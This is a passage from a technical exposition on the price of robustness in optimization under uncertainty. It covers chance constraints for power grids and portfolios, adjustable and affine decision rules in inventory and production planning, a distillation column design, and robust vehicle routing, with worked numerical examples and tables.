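Even the smallest sufficient sample usually makes the solution safer than required. For the power line, the only decision is the planned flow, so the buffer equals the largest sampled error. To be 99.9% sure that the overload rate is at most 5%, the operator needs 0.95ᴺ ≤ 0.001, or 135 scenarios. The typical buffer is then 2.57 standard deviations and the average overload rate is 0.7%, about the same as with the exponential bound. The original formula would require 526 scenarios and give a typical buffer of 3.0 standard deviations. The operator needs the extra protection because the sample may be unrepresentative, and a buffer aimed at exactly 5% would exceed that overload rate about half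 the time.

### Splitting a joint constraint

An operator may want a 95% probability that all lines stay within their limits at the same time. The usual method uses the union bound, which means that the probability of at least one line exceeding its limit is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. With 100 lines, the operator can allow each a 0.05% risk, which requires a buffer of 3.29 standard deviations if errors are normally distributed.

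If the lines fail independently, the split makes the buffer only slightly larger than the exact value of 3.28. But if the same gust overloads all of them, a buffer of 1.645 would be enough. The split then doubles the buffer and reduces the joint failure rate to 0.05%, a hundredth of what the operator allowed.

The equal split is also wasteful if only a few lines ever come close to their limits. If only two of the 100 do, the operator could allow each of them a 2.5% risk and hold a buffer of 1.96 standard deviations. Software can't easily find the best split, because treating the individual risks as decision variables makes the problem nonconvex, as Nemirovski and Shapiro explain. They use equal shares as the simplest solution.

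Combining approximations increases the buffer further. *Continuous-Time Aggregation of Massive Flexible HVAC Loads Considering Uncertainty for Reserve Provision* (2026) splits the joint risk equally among the constraints, then applies the Chebyshev bound to each. For ten constraints and a joint risk of 5%, this requires a buffer of √199 = 14.1 standard deviations per constraint, compared with 2.58 under the same split if the errors are normal. For 100 constraints, it requires 44.7.

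### A portfolio and tuning by simulation

Nemirovski and Shapiro measured the two costs in an investment problem. An investor divides one dollar among cash and 64 risky assets, whose expected profits range up to 10%. Each risky return depends on its own random factor and on eight factors shared by all assets. The investor wants the highest profit that the portfolio will reach with a probability of at least 95%. The researchers tested each portfolio in 10,000 simulations:

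| Portfolio | Profit promised with 95% probability | How often it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential bound | 5.86% | 0.2% |
| Scenario approach, 14,684 scenarios | 5.57% | 0.1% |
| Exponential bound, tuned | 6.89% | 4.3% |
| Scenario approach, tuned to 550 scenarios | 6.74% | 4.0% |
| Full protection | 0% | never |

Tuning means entering a higher risk than the one wanted, checking the resulting plan by simulation, and repeating until the measured risk is just within the limit. For the exponential bound, the researchers had to enter 30% to get a portfolio that fell short 4.3% of the time. For the power line, the operator would have to enter an allowed risk of 12.5% for CVaR, 26% for the exponential bound and 27% for the Chebyshev bound to get the exact buffer of 1.645.

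The results let us roughly divide the total cost between the protection the investor asked for and the approximation. If every return equalled its expected value, the best profit would be 9.50%. The exponential bound guarantees 5.86% at the allowed risk, a loss of 3.64 percentage points. Nemirovski and Shapiro also computed, with 99.9% confidence, that no portfolio can guarantee more than 7.99% at that risk, so the protection costs at least 1.51 points. It costs at most 2.61 points, because the tuned portfolio achieves 6.89%. The remaining 1.03 to 2.13 points, between 28% and 59% of the total loss, come from the approximation.

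Tuning recovers 1.03 points, but it works only when simulation can measure the risk. For risks of 0.5% or 0.1%, the researchers estimate that confirming a plan with 99.99% confidence takes over 100,000 simulations, even if its true risk is 10% below the limit. The scenario approach would need 209,571 scenarios for a 0.5% risk and 1,259,771 for a 0.1% risk. The exponential bound requires no more work at these lower risks, and the guaranteed profit is still 5.00% at a 0.5% risk and 4.45% at a 0.1% risk. Under full protection, the guaranteed profit is zero, because any of the risky assets could lose almost all its value, so the investor keeps the money in cash. Accepting a 0.1% risk therefore recovers most of the profit available at a 5% risk.

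### Electricity dispatch

Grid operators decide every 15 to 60 minutes how much each power plant should generate. The standard calculation, called optimal power flow, treats the wind forecast as exact. If the wind then changes, controllable plants automatically raise or lower their output in fixed proportions, and some lines may carry more than their limit. An overloaded line heats up, sags and may eventually shut down, which shifts its load to other lines.

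In *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett (2012) limit each line's probability of overload separately. They assume that forecast errors are normally distributed and independent between wind farms, which lets them calculate the exact buffer each line needs. Their method sets each plant's planned output and its share in compensating for wind forecast errors.

The main test used a model of the Polish grid with 2,746 nodes and 18 wind farms supplying 20% of the power. Under the standard plan, two lines were overloaded half the time and another was overloaded a third of the time. The chance-constrained plan cut the largest overload probability by a factor of 200, to about 0.25%, and raised the cost by less than 1%.

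In another run on the Polish grid, the algorithm first ignored the wind-related buffers on the lines, then gradually added the ones that mattered. The cost rose from 7.0933 to 7.0965 million, or 0.05%. Many plans cost almost the same, so the difficulty was finding a safe one.

Bienstock and colleagues also compared their method with a cruder way to protect the lines. In a 39-node grid with 30% wind power, the standard plan overloaded five lines more than 5% of the time, even with a 10% buffer on every line. Wind power had to fall to 5% before the lines were safe. The standard plan then cost 1,275,020, almost five times the 264,000 of the chance-constrained plan with 30% wind. Treating wind power as free widens this gap, but a uniform buffer was clearly a poor substitute for changing the output of the right plants.

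These results cover each line separately and give little information about the chance that at least one line is overloaded. The Polish grid in these tests has 3,514 lines, each with a limit in both directions. Splitting a joint risk of 5% equally among these limits would allow each a risk of 0.0007% and require a buffer of 4.3 standard deviations. Brock, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy*, argue that such a large buffer is unnecessary when errors on different lines are strongly correlated. Protecting all lines together may then cost only slightly more than protecting one.

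Normal buffers can be accurate even in large problems. *Efficient Multi-Market Scheduling of Virtual Power Plants via Spectral Representation of Uncertainty* (2026) tested 161,613 constraints with 10,000 random draws each. Only 31 failed more than 5% of the time, and the highest failure rate was 5.17%. The sampling error at a true rate of 5% is about 0.2 percentage points, so these 31 cases could be due to chance. The test shows that the normal approximation fits the planner's model of the errors, but that model may be wrong.

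With CVaR, by contrast, a grid operator can pay for protection that makes no difference. *Risk-Aware Congestion Management with Capacity Limitation Contracts and Redispatch* (2025) compared several settings of the risk parameter, with a target of congestion at most 5% of the time. Raising the parameter from 5% to 7.5% lowered the cost without causing more congestion in data the planner had not used. Lowering it to 2.5% could bring congestion below the 5% target, but at a significant cost. This is the same kind of tuning as in the portfolio example, but the correction is much smaller.

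### Choosing which scenarios may fail

The scenario approach requires the plan to work in every sampled scenario. A less conservative method lets it fail in some of them. For each scenario s, the software adds a variable zₛ that equals 1 if the plan may fail there and 0 otherwise, and requires

z₁ + … + z_N ≤ αN

where α is the share of scenarios that may fail. *Explicit Ensemble Learning Surrogate for Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2025) writes the limits on all power lines in this form. Since a scenario counts only once, however many lines fail in it, no union bound is necessary and the correlation between lines is included automatically.

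Suppose the operator of the single power line draws 1,000 scenarios and again wants to be 99.9% sure that the true overload rate is at most 5%. The plan may then fail in about 29 of them. The buffer equals the 30th largest error, so it typically shrinks to about 1.9 standard deviations, from 2.57 when the plan had to work in all of 135 scenarios. The average overload rate rises from 0.7% to 3.0%. Allowing 50 failures would shrink the buffer further, but the true overload rate would then exceed 5% about half the time.

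With many decision variables, the software has to search for the best scenarios to give up. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 out of 1,000. Good solvers can rule out most of them, but large problems often still take too long to solve.

ALSO-X, the method Jiang and Xie analyze, avoids this search. It guesses a cost and finds the plan within that cost with the smallest average constraint violation. If this plan fails in no more than the allowed share of scenarios, the method tries a lower cost, and otherwise a higher one. Each step is a convex problem. Jiang and Xie prove that the final plan is at least as good as the CVaR plan whenever the constraints and the set of possible plans are convex. This is compatible with CVaR being the tightest convex approximation, because ALSO-X solves a series of problems and checks the actual failure rate after each one.

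In the example of the town with two power plants, the cheapest acceptable plan buys half a unit. CVaR averages the worst third of cases, which here is the single worst scenario, so the plan has to work in all three. The town must then buy a third of a unit from each plant, which costs 33% more than the cheapest acceptable plan. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* describes the same effect in larger samples, where CVaR computed from the sample depends only on the worst scenario if the allowed risk times the number of scenarios is 1 or less.

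ALSO-X can miss the cheapest plan. With a budget of 0.6 units, buying 0.3 from each plant leaves a shortage of 0.1 MW in both storms. Buying 0.4 from plant A and 0.2 from plant B leaves a shortage of 0.2 MW in one storm and none in the other. Both plans have an average shortage of 0.1 MW, so ALSO-X may return the first and wrongly reject the 0.6-unit budget. An extended version, ALSO-X+, then chooses a scenario to ignore, improves the plan for the others and repeats these two steps. In this example it finds the cheapest plan.

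Jiang and Xie compared the methods on random problems with 20 to 100 variables, 400 to 1,000 scenarios and allowed risks of 5% and 10%:

| Type of problem | Improvement over CVaR with ALSO-X | Improvement with ALSO-X+ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below a limit, linear | about 4–8% | about 5–10% |
| Stay below a limit, quadratic | 1.2–3.0% | 1.5–3.4% |
| Meet a minimum requirement, linear | 10–19% | 11–20% |

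Each improvement is a lower limit on how much CVaR's over-satisfaction worsened the plan, because an even better plan may exist. In the problems with a minimum requirement, at least 11–20% of the CVaR plan's cost was avoidable. The calculations treated the sampled scenarios as the true distribution, so the improvement in practice could be smaller. ALSO-X+ also took longer than CVaR. On the largest minimum-requirement problems with a 5% risk, it needed 45 seconds and CVaR needed 0.3.

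The guarantee doesn't extend to yes-or-no decisions. Jiang and Xie give an example with such decisions where CVaR finds the optimal plan and ALSO-X doesn't. Grid planners have started to use ALSO-X anyway. *On the Concept of an Optimal Portfolio of Uncertain Flexible Loads* (2026) applies it to decide how much reserve power a group of flexible electricity users can offer.

### Over-satisfaction as insurance

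Some planners may not want to remove the extra protection, because the assumed distribution could be wrong. Bienstock and colleagues tested this on a model of the grid in the US Pacific Northwest. They computed a plan for normal errors with an allowed overload risk of 2.27% per line, which corresponds to a buffer of two standard deviations. They then simulated wind errors from other distributions and recorded the highest overload rate of any line:

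| Actual distribution | Highest overload rate |
|---|---|
| Normal | 2.27% |
| Logistic | 1.32% |
| Student's t, 2.5 degrees of freedom | 1.65% |
| Cauchy | 2.76% |
| Laplace | 2.97% |
| Weibull, strongly skewed (shape 1.2) | 4.57% |

Assuming the wrong distribution shape at most doubled the risk of overload, and some distributions with more extreme errors than the normal distribution lowered it. Wrong parameters increased the risk more. The highest overload rate rose to nearly 6% when the actual standard deviations were 25% larger than assumed, and to 15% when the forecast averages were wrong by 25%.

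The exponential bound would have protected against some of this. For a risk of 2.27%, it requires a buffer of 2.75 standard deviations instead of 2. With standard deviations 25% larger than assumed, a line with this buffer would be overloaded 1.4% of the time, still within the limit. With the wrong averages, the rate would be about 4% instead of 15%. A tuned plan has a smaller buffer, justified by a simulation that uses the same assumptions about the errors as the plan. If those assumptions are wrong, the plan fails more often than the simulation predicts.

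Errors shared between wind farms are as dangerous as the shared weighing error was for the parcels. Suppose a limit on the total output of 18 equal wind farms has a buffer of two standard deviations, calculated as if their errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the limit would fail 11% of the time instead of 2.27%. Even with the exponential buffer, it would fail 4.7% of the time.

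Over-satisfaction protects against wrong assumptions, but the planner doesn't choose how much. At an allowed risk of 5%, the exponential buffer is enough even if the true standard deviation is 49% larger than assumed. At a risk of 0.1%, it is enough only if the true value is at most 20% larger. The protection is therefore smaller at low allowed risks, where planners need it more because they usually have the least data about very rare errors.

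An operator who thinks the standard deviation could be 25% too low can allow for that explicitly by multiplying the exact buffer by 1.25. At a 5% risk, this gives 2.06 standard deviations, the same as CVaR, but the operator knows what the extra 2.1 MW of unused capacity is for and can reduce it when better data arrive. Bienstock and colleagues offer a version of their method in which the averages and variances of the wind errors may lie anywhere in a chosen uncertainty set, including one with a budget of uncertainty.

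Better estimates of uncertainty can replace part of the safety margin. *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation* (2025) fits a mixture of normal distributions directly to the quantities that enter each constraint, such as the total error affecting one line. This reduced constraint violations and made them less variable on data the planner had not used, including skewed forecast errors from the Nordic electricity market.

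The amount of protection in a distributionally robust constraint can also depend on the data. Brock and colleagues require the joint constraint to hold for every distribution within a distance r of the observed one, measured by relative entropy. For a large number S of observations, they prove that the plan satisfies the constraints with a probability of at least about 1 − ε − exp(−rS). As S grows, the operator can keep the same guarantee with a smaller r, and so with less extra protection. They also prove that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a lower generation cost. The Chebyshev buffer, by contrast, stays at 4.36 standard deviations however many observations show that the errors are close to normal.

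## Production and inventory plans: what is recovered when decisions can wait

In the previous section's electricity plans, some power plants adjust their output when the wind changes, so the operator doesn't fix every number in advance. A factory planning a year of output can also leave some decisions until later, because it will know January's sales before it sets February's production. In the basic robust counterpart, however, all the production numbers are set at the start and must work for every possible course of demand. Decisions fixed in this way are called **static**, while those that may depend on data already observed are called **adjustable**.

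### A shop with two orders

Suppose a shop sells between 80 and 120 units a week for two weeks. It starts with no stock, places an order at the beginning of each week and must never run out. A unit costs 10 dollars, and each unit left at the end of a week costs 1 dollar to store. Stock left after the second week is worthless. If the shop knew it would sell exactly 100 units each week, it would order 100 each week and pay 2,000 dollars in total.

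With a static plan, the shop must order 120 units each week, because demand may be 120 in both weeks. If it then sells 100 a week, it pays $2,400 for the goods and $60 for storage.

With an adjustable plan, the shop also orders 120 units at first, but its second order replaces only what it sold in the first week. It therefore starts the second week with 120 units again, which is always enough.

| Plan | Cost if demand is 100 each week | Highest possible cost |
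|---|---|---|
| Static | 2,460 | 2,520 |
| Adjustable | 2,240 | 2,440 |
| Full hindsight | 2,000 | 2,400 |

The first column also gives the average cost if demand is symmetric around 100. Under nominal data, the price of robustness falls from 23% to 12% when the second order can wait. The gap between optimal values falls much less, from 26% to 22%. Even with full hindsight, the gap would be 20%, since the shop has to buy 240 units when customers want 240.

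Without hindsight, no ordering plan can guarantee a cost below 2,440 dollars. If the shop sells 120 units in the first week, it must have bought 240 in total before the second week begins. If it then sells only 80 in the second week, it has paid 2,400 dollars for goods and 40 for storage.

The static plan becomes much more expensive over more weeks, because the shop has to add another 20 units of protection every week. After 24 weeks of normal sales, it has 480 unsold units and has paid 34,800 dollars, 45% more than the nominal 24,000. A shop that replaces what it sold pays 24,680 dollars, only 2.8% above nominal, because its buffer stays at 20 units however long it trades.

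A chance constraint would also shrink the static buffer. If weekly demand is independent and spread evenly between 80 and 120 units, the total over 24 weeks has a standard deviation of about 57 units, and a 5% risk of running out in the last week requires a buffer of about 93 units instead of 480. That is still more than four times the adjustable buffer, and it relies on errors being independent from week to week, whereas the adjustable plan works even if demand is high every week.

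### Affine decision rules

In principle, an adjustable decision can be any function of the data observed so far. *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* (Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues, 2004) extended robust optimization to such decisions. The planner then has to find the best functions as well as the best numbers, which is usually far too hard. Even if the functions are limited to polynomials, there can be too many coefficients to choose. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization*, a single polynomial of degree 10 in 20 variables has about 30 million.

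An **affine decision rule** is a constant plus a weighted sum of the observed data, so a rule that uses 20 observed values has only 21 coefficients. The shop's second order is one example. Another is the electricity plan in which each power plant covers a fixed share of the error in the wind forecast.

To see why affine rules are tractable, take a constraint with static decisions x and adjustable decisions y:

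(a + Pζ)ᵀx + gᵀy ≤ d

Here ζ lists the uncertain amounts, each between −1 and 1, and the coefficients g on the adjustable decisions are certain. Now substitute the rule y = u + Vζ, where the planner sets an entry of V to zero if the decision comes too early to use that piece of data:

aᵀx + gᵀu + (Pᵀx + Vᵀg)ᵀζ ≤ d

This is linear in ζ, so the worst case over the box has the same form as for a static plan:

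aᵀx + gᵀu + ‖Pᵀx + Vᵀg‖₁ ≤ d

The solver optimizes x, u and V together, and the problem remains a linear program. When V = 0, the buffer equals the static buffer, ‖Pᵀx‖₁. A well-chosen V shrinks the buffer because the response Vᵀg cancels part of the effect of the data.

In the shop, write the two weeks' demand as 100 + 20ζ₁ and 100 + 20ζ₂, the first order as w, and the second as u + vζ₁. The shop doesn't run out in the second week if

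w + u ≥ 200 + |20 − v| + 20

A static plan has v = 0, so w + u must be 240. With v = 20, the second order fully offsets the error in the first week's demand, so w + u can drop to 220. The last 20 units protect against the second week's demand, which the shop can't observe before it orders.

The derivation fails if g is also uncertain, for example if a supplier delivers an unpredictable share of each order. The term gᵀVζ then contains products of uncertain numbers, and finding the worst case is generally intractable. Researchers call the tractable case, where g is known, **fixed recourse**.

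Some variables in a model, such as storage costs, follow from orders and demand and aren't decisions themselves. The Georgia Tech lecture recommends letting these "analysis variables" depend on all the data. If the shop's model had to fix each week's storage cost in advance, it would combine the most expensive purchases with the largest leftovers from the first week, even though high purchases occur only when the first week leaves nothing over. The highest calculated cost would be 2,480 dollars instead of 2,440, although the shop would do nothing differently.

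When the uncertainty set is a short list of scenarios, the model can contain a separate copy of the later decisions for each one, so the planner doesn't need a formula for the rule. If the constraints are linear and recourse is fixed, the resulting plan also covers every mixture of the scenarios. But a box of 24 uncertain demands has almost 17 million corners, which is why planners use affine rules for long horizons.

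### When waiting lowers the worst case

The Georgia Tech lecture proves that waiting to decide doesn't reduce the guaranteed cost in a linear problem with bounded decisions if every constraint has its own uncertain data, unrelated to the data in the others. In such a problem, if no static plan can guarantee a certain cost, there is a single set of data for which no plan can achieve it, even one chosen after the data are known.

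Waiting can help when the same data affect several constraints. The lecture gives a small example in which the planner minimizes x₁ subject to

x₂ ≥ ½ζx₁ + 1 and x₁ ≥ (2 − ζ)x₂

where ζ lies between 0 and 0.9. The first constraint is hardest to meet at ζ = 0.9 and the second at ζ = 0. A static plan has to survive both, although they can't happen together, and x₁ must be 20. If the planner chooses x₂ after seeing ζ, x₁ only needs to be about 2.41. With ζ fixed at 0 the optimum is 2, so the gap falls from 900% to 21%. As the upper limit on ζ approaches 1, the static value grows without bound, while the adjustable one stays at 2.41.

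Adjustable decisions can also let errors cancel by bringing them into the same constraint. The lecture describes a construction project in which the manager can pay to speed up each job. In the static version, each constraint contains the uncertain duration of only one job, so errors can't cancel, and accepting a 10% risk per constraint is hardly cheaper than full protection. The short constraints in PILOT4 caused the same problem. If the manager decides how much to speed up a job after seeing how long the earlier ones took, many of the constraints contain several independent durations, and a chance constraint becomes much less restrictive.

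In *On the Power of Robust Solutions in Two-Stage Stochastic and Adaptive Optimization*, Bertsimas and Goyal bound how much a static plan can lose when the planner must meet or exceed uncertain requirements and all costs and quantities are nonnegative. If each requirement varies within its own interval, a static plan has the same worst-case cost as a fully adjustable one. If the uncertainty set is symmetric around a central case, as an ellipsoid is, the static plan's worst-case cost is at most twice as high.

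The factor of two arises because requirements vary symmetrically around their central values and can't be negative, so none can exceed twice its central value. Doubling every quantity in a plan that meets the central case therefore gives a plan that meets every case. Any adjustable plan must also cover the central case, so the doubled plan costs at most twice as much as the adjustable plan does in its worst case.

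Under similar conditions, a static plan also costs at most twice the average cost of the best adjustable plan. This limit can be reached even with a single interval. If demand is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 tonnes, a buyer with a static plan must buy 2 tonnes, while a buyer who can wait buys 1 tonne on average. Both buy 2 tonnes in the worst case, so comparing only worst cases would not show any benefit from waiting.

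Without symmetry, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a storm may hit any of 20 towns and repairs will require at most 100 workers in total. A utility that has to station workers in advance needs 100 in every town, or 2,000 in all, while one that can send them after the storm needs 100.

These bounds apply only to "at least" requirements. As Bertsimas and Goyal note, they don't extend to problems that also have upper limits, such as a warehouse's capacity.

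### What affine rules lose

Affine rules include static plans as a special case, so in the problems above they also lose at most a factor of two, and often they lose nothing. In the storm example, the rule "send each town as many workers as it needs" is affine and recovers the whole difference between 2,000 and 100.

In that example, the possible needs form a shape with 21 corners, one with no damage and 20 in which a single town needs all the workers. An affine function of 20 numbers can take any chosen values at these 21 corners, so an affine rule can copy whatever the best rule does there. With fixed recourse and linear constraints, an affine rule that works at the corners also works everywhere between them, so it matches the best rule's worst-case cost. Under those conditions, the same argument applies to any shape with one more corner than it has dimensions.

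The Georgia Tech lecture also uses this argument for boxes. If a rule adds up separate functions of each uncertain number, replacing curved functions with straight lines doesn't worsen the worst case, because a straight line can match any function at the two ends of an interval. Bertsimas and Goyal also cite a proof by Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo that affine rules are optimal for one-dimensional problems over several periods with box constraints. Managing the stock of a single product is a typical one-dimensional problem.

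Affine rules do lose when the best response is the same for errors in opposite directions. In another of the lecture's examples, the planner minimizes a static decision x₂ and may choose x₁ after seeing two uncertain numbers, which lie in a circle of radius 1:

x₁ ≥ |ζ₁| and x₂ ≥ x₁ + |0.6ζ₁ + 0.8ζ₂|

The best rule is x₁ = |ζ₁|, which gives a worst case of about 1.79. An affine rule that rises when ζ₁ is positive must fall by the same amount when ζ₁ is negative. Since x₁ must be at least 1 at both ends, the rule's constant must be at least 1. At the two points where the last term equals 1, the rule again averages at least 1, so x₂ must be at least 2. The affine rule is therefore 12% worse than the best rule and no better than a static plan.

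The planner can fix this by treating the positive and negative parts of each number as separate data. The rule remains affine in the longer list but can now rise in both directions, and the worst case falls to 1.79. But if the list includes all products of pairs of numbers, the problem is tractable when the numbers range over an ellipsoid and generally intractable when they range over a box.

### Three factories and a warehouse

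The best-known test of affine rules is a production problem from the 2004 paper by Ben-Tal and colleagues. In the online example *Joint Production-Inventory*, three factories supply one warehouse over 24 periods. The planner minimizes the highest possible production cost while keeping the stock between a lower and an upper limit. Another online version, *Robust Production*, gives each factory a capacity of 567 units per two-week period. The factories' base costs per unit are 1, 1.5 and 2, and each varies by up to 50% with the season. If each production decision can depend on all earlier demands, the affine rules have 900 coefficients.

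De Ruiter, Brekelmans and den Hertog (2015), in *The impact of the existence of multiple adjustable robust solutions*, repeated the experiment with demand errors of up to 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% in each period. A static plan, which fixes the production schedule in advance, can keep the stock within its limits at 2.5% but not at the larger error levels.

This happens because errors in demand accumulate. Suppose demand averages 1,000 units per period. Over 24 periods, the highest and lowest possible total demand differ by 1,200 units with errors of 2.5%, and by 2,400 with errors of 5%. Under a fixed schedule, the final stock varies by the same amount. Once this exceeds the difference between the warehouse's upper and lower limits, no fixed schedule is robust, so the static price of robustness can't be expressed as a percentage. The same was true of the five NETLIB problems that had no robust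 plan. Affine rules work even with errors of 20%, because the factories can correct the stock as they go.

At 2.5%, where both kinds of plan exist, the static plan costs 35,279 and the affine rules guarantee a cost of at most 35,105. Waiting to decide therefore lowers the worst-case cost by just 0.5%. It can lower the average cost by 3.8%, but only if the solver returns the right rules.

### Different plans with the same worst case

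The shop's second order shows how this problem arises. One rule is to replace all first-week sales, which guarantees a cost of at most 2,440 dollars. Another is to order 116 units, plus a fifth of any first-week sales above 100 or minus a fifth of any shortfall below 100. Its highest cost is also 2,440 dollars, because the shop orders 120 units under both rules after selling 120. After normal or low sales, however, the shop orders far too much under the second rule, so its average cost is 2,416 dollars, compared with 2,240 under the first. A solver that minimizes only the highest cost could return either rule.

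To measure how much this matters for the factories, de Ruiter and colleagues first computed the lowest possible worst-case cost. They then held that worst case fixed and searched for the plans with the lowest and highest average cost. This average cost equals the cost when demand matches the forecast, because cost is linear in demand.

| Largest demand error | Highest possible cost (all plans) | Average cost, best plan | Average cost, plan the solver returned first | Average cost, worst plan |
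|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 35,105 | 33,932 | 35,105 | 35,105 |
| 5% | 36,389 | 34,073 | 35,953 | 36,389 |
| 10% | 38,990 | 34,416 | 38,136 | 38,990 |
| 20% | 44,273 | 35,077 | 40,174 | 42,766 |

With errors of 20%, the solver's first plan costs 14.5% more on average than the best one, and the worst plan costs 21.9% more. For one pattern of demand over time, the worst plan costs 59.4% more. These percentages compare robust plans with each other, not with the nominal optimum.

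The same results also give a lower limit on the price of robustness. In a further experiment, the researchers found rules that withstand errors of 2.5% and cost 33,919 when demand matches the forecast, so the nominal optimum can't be higher than that. With protection against errors of 20%, the loss under nominal data is therefore at least 3.4% for the best plan, 18.4% for the solver's first plan and 26.1% for the worst plan. The gap between optimal values is at least 30.5% for all three. The price for the same problem, uncertainty set and guarantee can thus be about 3% or about 30%, depending on which plan the solver returns and which measure the researcher reports.

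The average costs in the 2004 paper matched those of the best plan, although the paper mentions no second optimization. De Ruiter and colleagues tried several algorithms and settings, but never got a plan nearly as good from the first optimization without a second one. The original result seems to have depended partly on luck in which plan the solver returned.

A solver can also return a poor plan when the researcher allows more flexible rules, which makes comparisons between methods unreliable. The paper illustrates this with a toy problem that we can restate as a farmer's decision. The farmer plants a share x of one field and sells the crop at an unknown price a between 0 and 1. A second field will yield b + b², where b also lies between 0 and 1, and the farmer has to decide how much of that yield to promise to a buyer. In the worst case both a and b are zero, so every sensible plan has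 a guaranteed income of zero. The average incomes, with a and b spread evenly, are very different:

| Amount promised from the second field | Average income, good choice | Average income, poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Affine in b | 1 | 0.25 |
| Any function of b | 1.33 | 0.125 |

Under the poor plans, the farmer leaves the first field empty and promises less than the second can supply. A researcher who happened to get the good static plan and the poor nonlinear one would conclude that flexibility reduces income by three quarters.

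The second optimization by Iancu and Trichakis rules out these poor choices. For the factories, the planner could also minimize the average cost and require only that the stock stay within its limits for all demands in the set. With errors of 20%, this raised the highest possible cost from 44,273 to 44,298, or by 0.06%, and the solution was unique. The guarantee on cost therefore added almost nothing to the average cost in this problem. Most of the extra cost came from keeping the stock within its limits.

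In practice, a factory would carry out the first period's production, observe demand and optimize again, rather than follow the original rules for a whole year. De Ruiter and colleagues simulated this with 100 random demand sequences. The average difference between good and poor plans shrank to at most 0.1%, and the largest difference in any simulation was 0.7%. The plans almost always had the same immediate production and differed mainly in later periods.

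The same is true of the shop, where both rules start with an order of 120 units. If the shop optimizes again after the first week, it will order only what it needs to get back to 120. For the farmer, optimizing again comes too late, because a field left empty can't be planted after the price is known. Repeated optimization therefore helps only if the tied plans agree on the decisions that can't wait.

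With errors of 20%, repeated optimization lowered the factories' average cost from 35,077, under the best affine rules alone, to about 34,500. The saving is probably real, since the simulated average has a standard error of about 136, but it is only about 1.7% because the affine rules already provided most of the benefit of waiting.

### A distillation column

The chemical plants that Schwientek and colleagues study also combine static and adjustable decisions. Their example is a column that separates methanol from methyl formate. Its height, its diameter and the size of its heat exchangers are static, while the heating and the reflux ratio are adjustable. The reflux ratio is the amount of condensed liquid returned to the column relative to the amount drawn off. More reflux makes the products purer but uses more energy.

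The load could vary from 60% to 120% of its nominal value, the share of methyl formate in the feed from 78% to 82%, and a factor describing how the two liquids mix by 10% either way. The researchers combined these into 28 scenarios and gave each its own operating settings, instead of using an affine rule. They then compared the best trade-offs between investment and operating cost with the best trade-offs for a column whose settings never change. The costs below are scaled so that the highest value among the nominal designs is 1:

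| | Nominal | Robust, adjustable operation | Robust, fixed operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest investment | 0.339 | 0.387 | 0.504 |
| Lowest operating cost (worst case for robust designs) | 0.902 | 0.945 | 1.253 |
| Column diameter | 0.96–1.01 m | 1.07–1.13 m | 1.26–1.37 m |
| Reflux ratio | 0.59–0.77 | 0.63–0.83 | 1.27–1.71 |

With fixed operation, the lowest guaranteed operating cost is 39% above the lowest nominal one. Adjustable operation reduces the gap to 5%. Most of the difference comes from the reflux ratios. If nobody can change the settings, the column has to run all year with enough reflux for the most difficult feed, and that much reflux also requires a wider column and larger heat exchangers.

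Adjusting the operating settings was not enough to make the nominal designs work in every scenario. The researchers tried to adapt the settings of five of these designs to each of the 28 scenarios. Each design could meet both the product requirements and the planned costs in only 11 to 13 scenarios. In 7 to 15 others, depending on the design, no setting met all the requirements, usually because a column or heat exchanger of a given size can't handle every combination of load and feed.

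These figures compare worst cases with nominal values. Under nominal conditions, after the settings were reoptimized, expensive robust columns had the same operating cost as nominal columns requiring the same investment, so their price of robustness was zero. For cheaper columns, reoptimizing the settings could not fully make up for a design that was not the best for nominal conditions. The cheapest robust column also required 14% more investment than the cheapest nominal one. Later adjustments cannot recover that money, because the company must pay for the equipment before it knows which feed will arrive.

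## Vehicle routes under uncertain demand

A delivery company often has to decide which customers each vehicle will serve before it knows how much they will order. In the **capacitated vehicle routing problem**, m identical vehicles with capacity C start and end at a depot, and each customer gets exactly one visit. The planner looks for the routes with the lowest total travel cost that satisfy

sum of dᵢ over all customers i on route R ≤ C, for every route R

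where dᵢ is the demand of customer i. In the robust version, the same routes must satisfy this condition for every list of demands in the uncertainty set. Travel cost doesn't depend on demand, so the gap between optimal values and the loss under nominal data are the same.

### Why the price moves in jumps

Suppose a company has two vehicles that can carry 100 crates each. Three shops in a village 50 km east of the depot and two shops in a village 50 km west need 28 crates each. A roadside shop on the way east, 10 km from the depot, needs 10 crates. The shortest plan sends one vehicle east with 94 crates and the other west with 56, for a total of 200 km (ignoring distances within the villages).

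If every demand may rise by up to the same percentage, the best robust plan changes twice:

| Largest increase in demand | Change to the routes | Distance | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6.3% | None | 200 km | 0% |
| 6.4% to 19.0% | The western vehicle also serves the roadside shop | 220 km | 10% |
| 19.1% to 78% | A third vehicle drives east | 300 km | 50% |

If demand rises by 20%, the three eastern shops need 100.8 crates, which is 0.8 more than one vehicle can carry, so the company has to send another. The original two vehicles together have room for all 180 crates, but the five large orders can't be divided evenly between them without splitting one.

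The price of robustness jumps in the same way when a budget of uncertainty limits how many shops can order 20% more than expected. With a limit of one shop, the nominal routes are still good enough. With a limit of two, the price is 10%, and with three it is 50%.

### Measured costs and unmet demand

Sungur, Ordóñez and Dessouky (2008), in *A robust optimization approach for the capacitated vehicle routing problem*, measured the price on 74 benchmark problems with 15 to 100 customers. They let each demand rise by up to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, drew five random scenarios, and used all mixtures of these as the uncertainty set. They also calculated how much demand the nominal routes could leave unmet in the worst case. The medians below cover only the problems for which they found an optimal robust plan:

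| Largest increase | Solved | No robust plan with the given fleet | Not solved in an hour | Median extra cost | Highest extra cost | Median unmet demand avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43 | 2 | 29 | 0% | 14.9% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 32 | 22 | 20 | 2.0% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| 15% | 22 | 40 | 12 | 3.8% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 13 | 58 | 3 | 5.4% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

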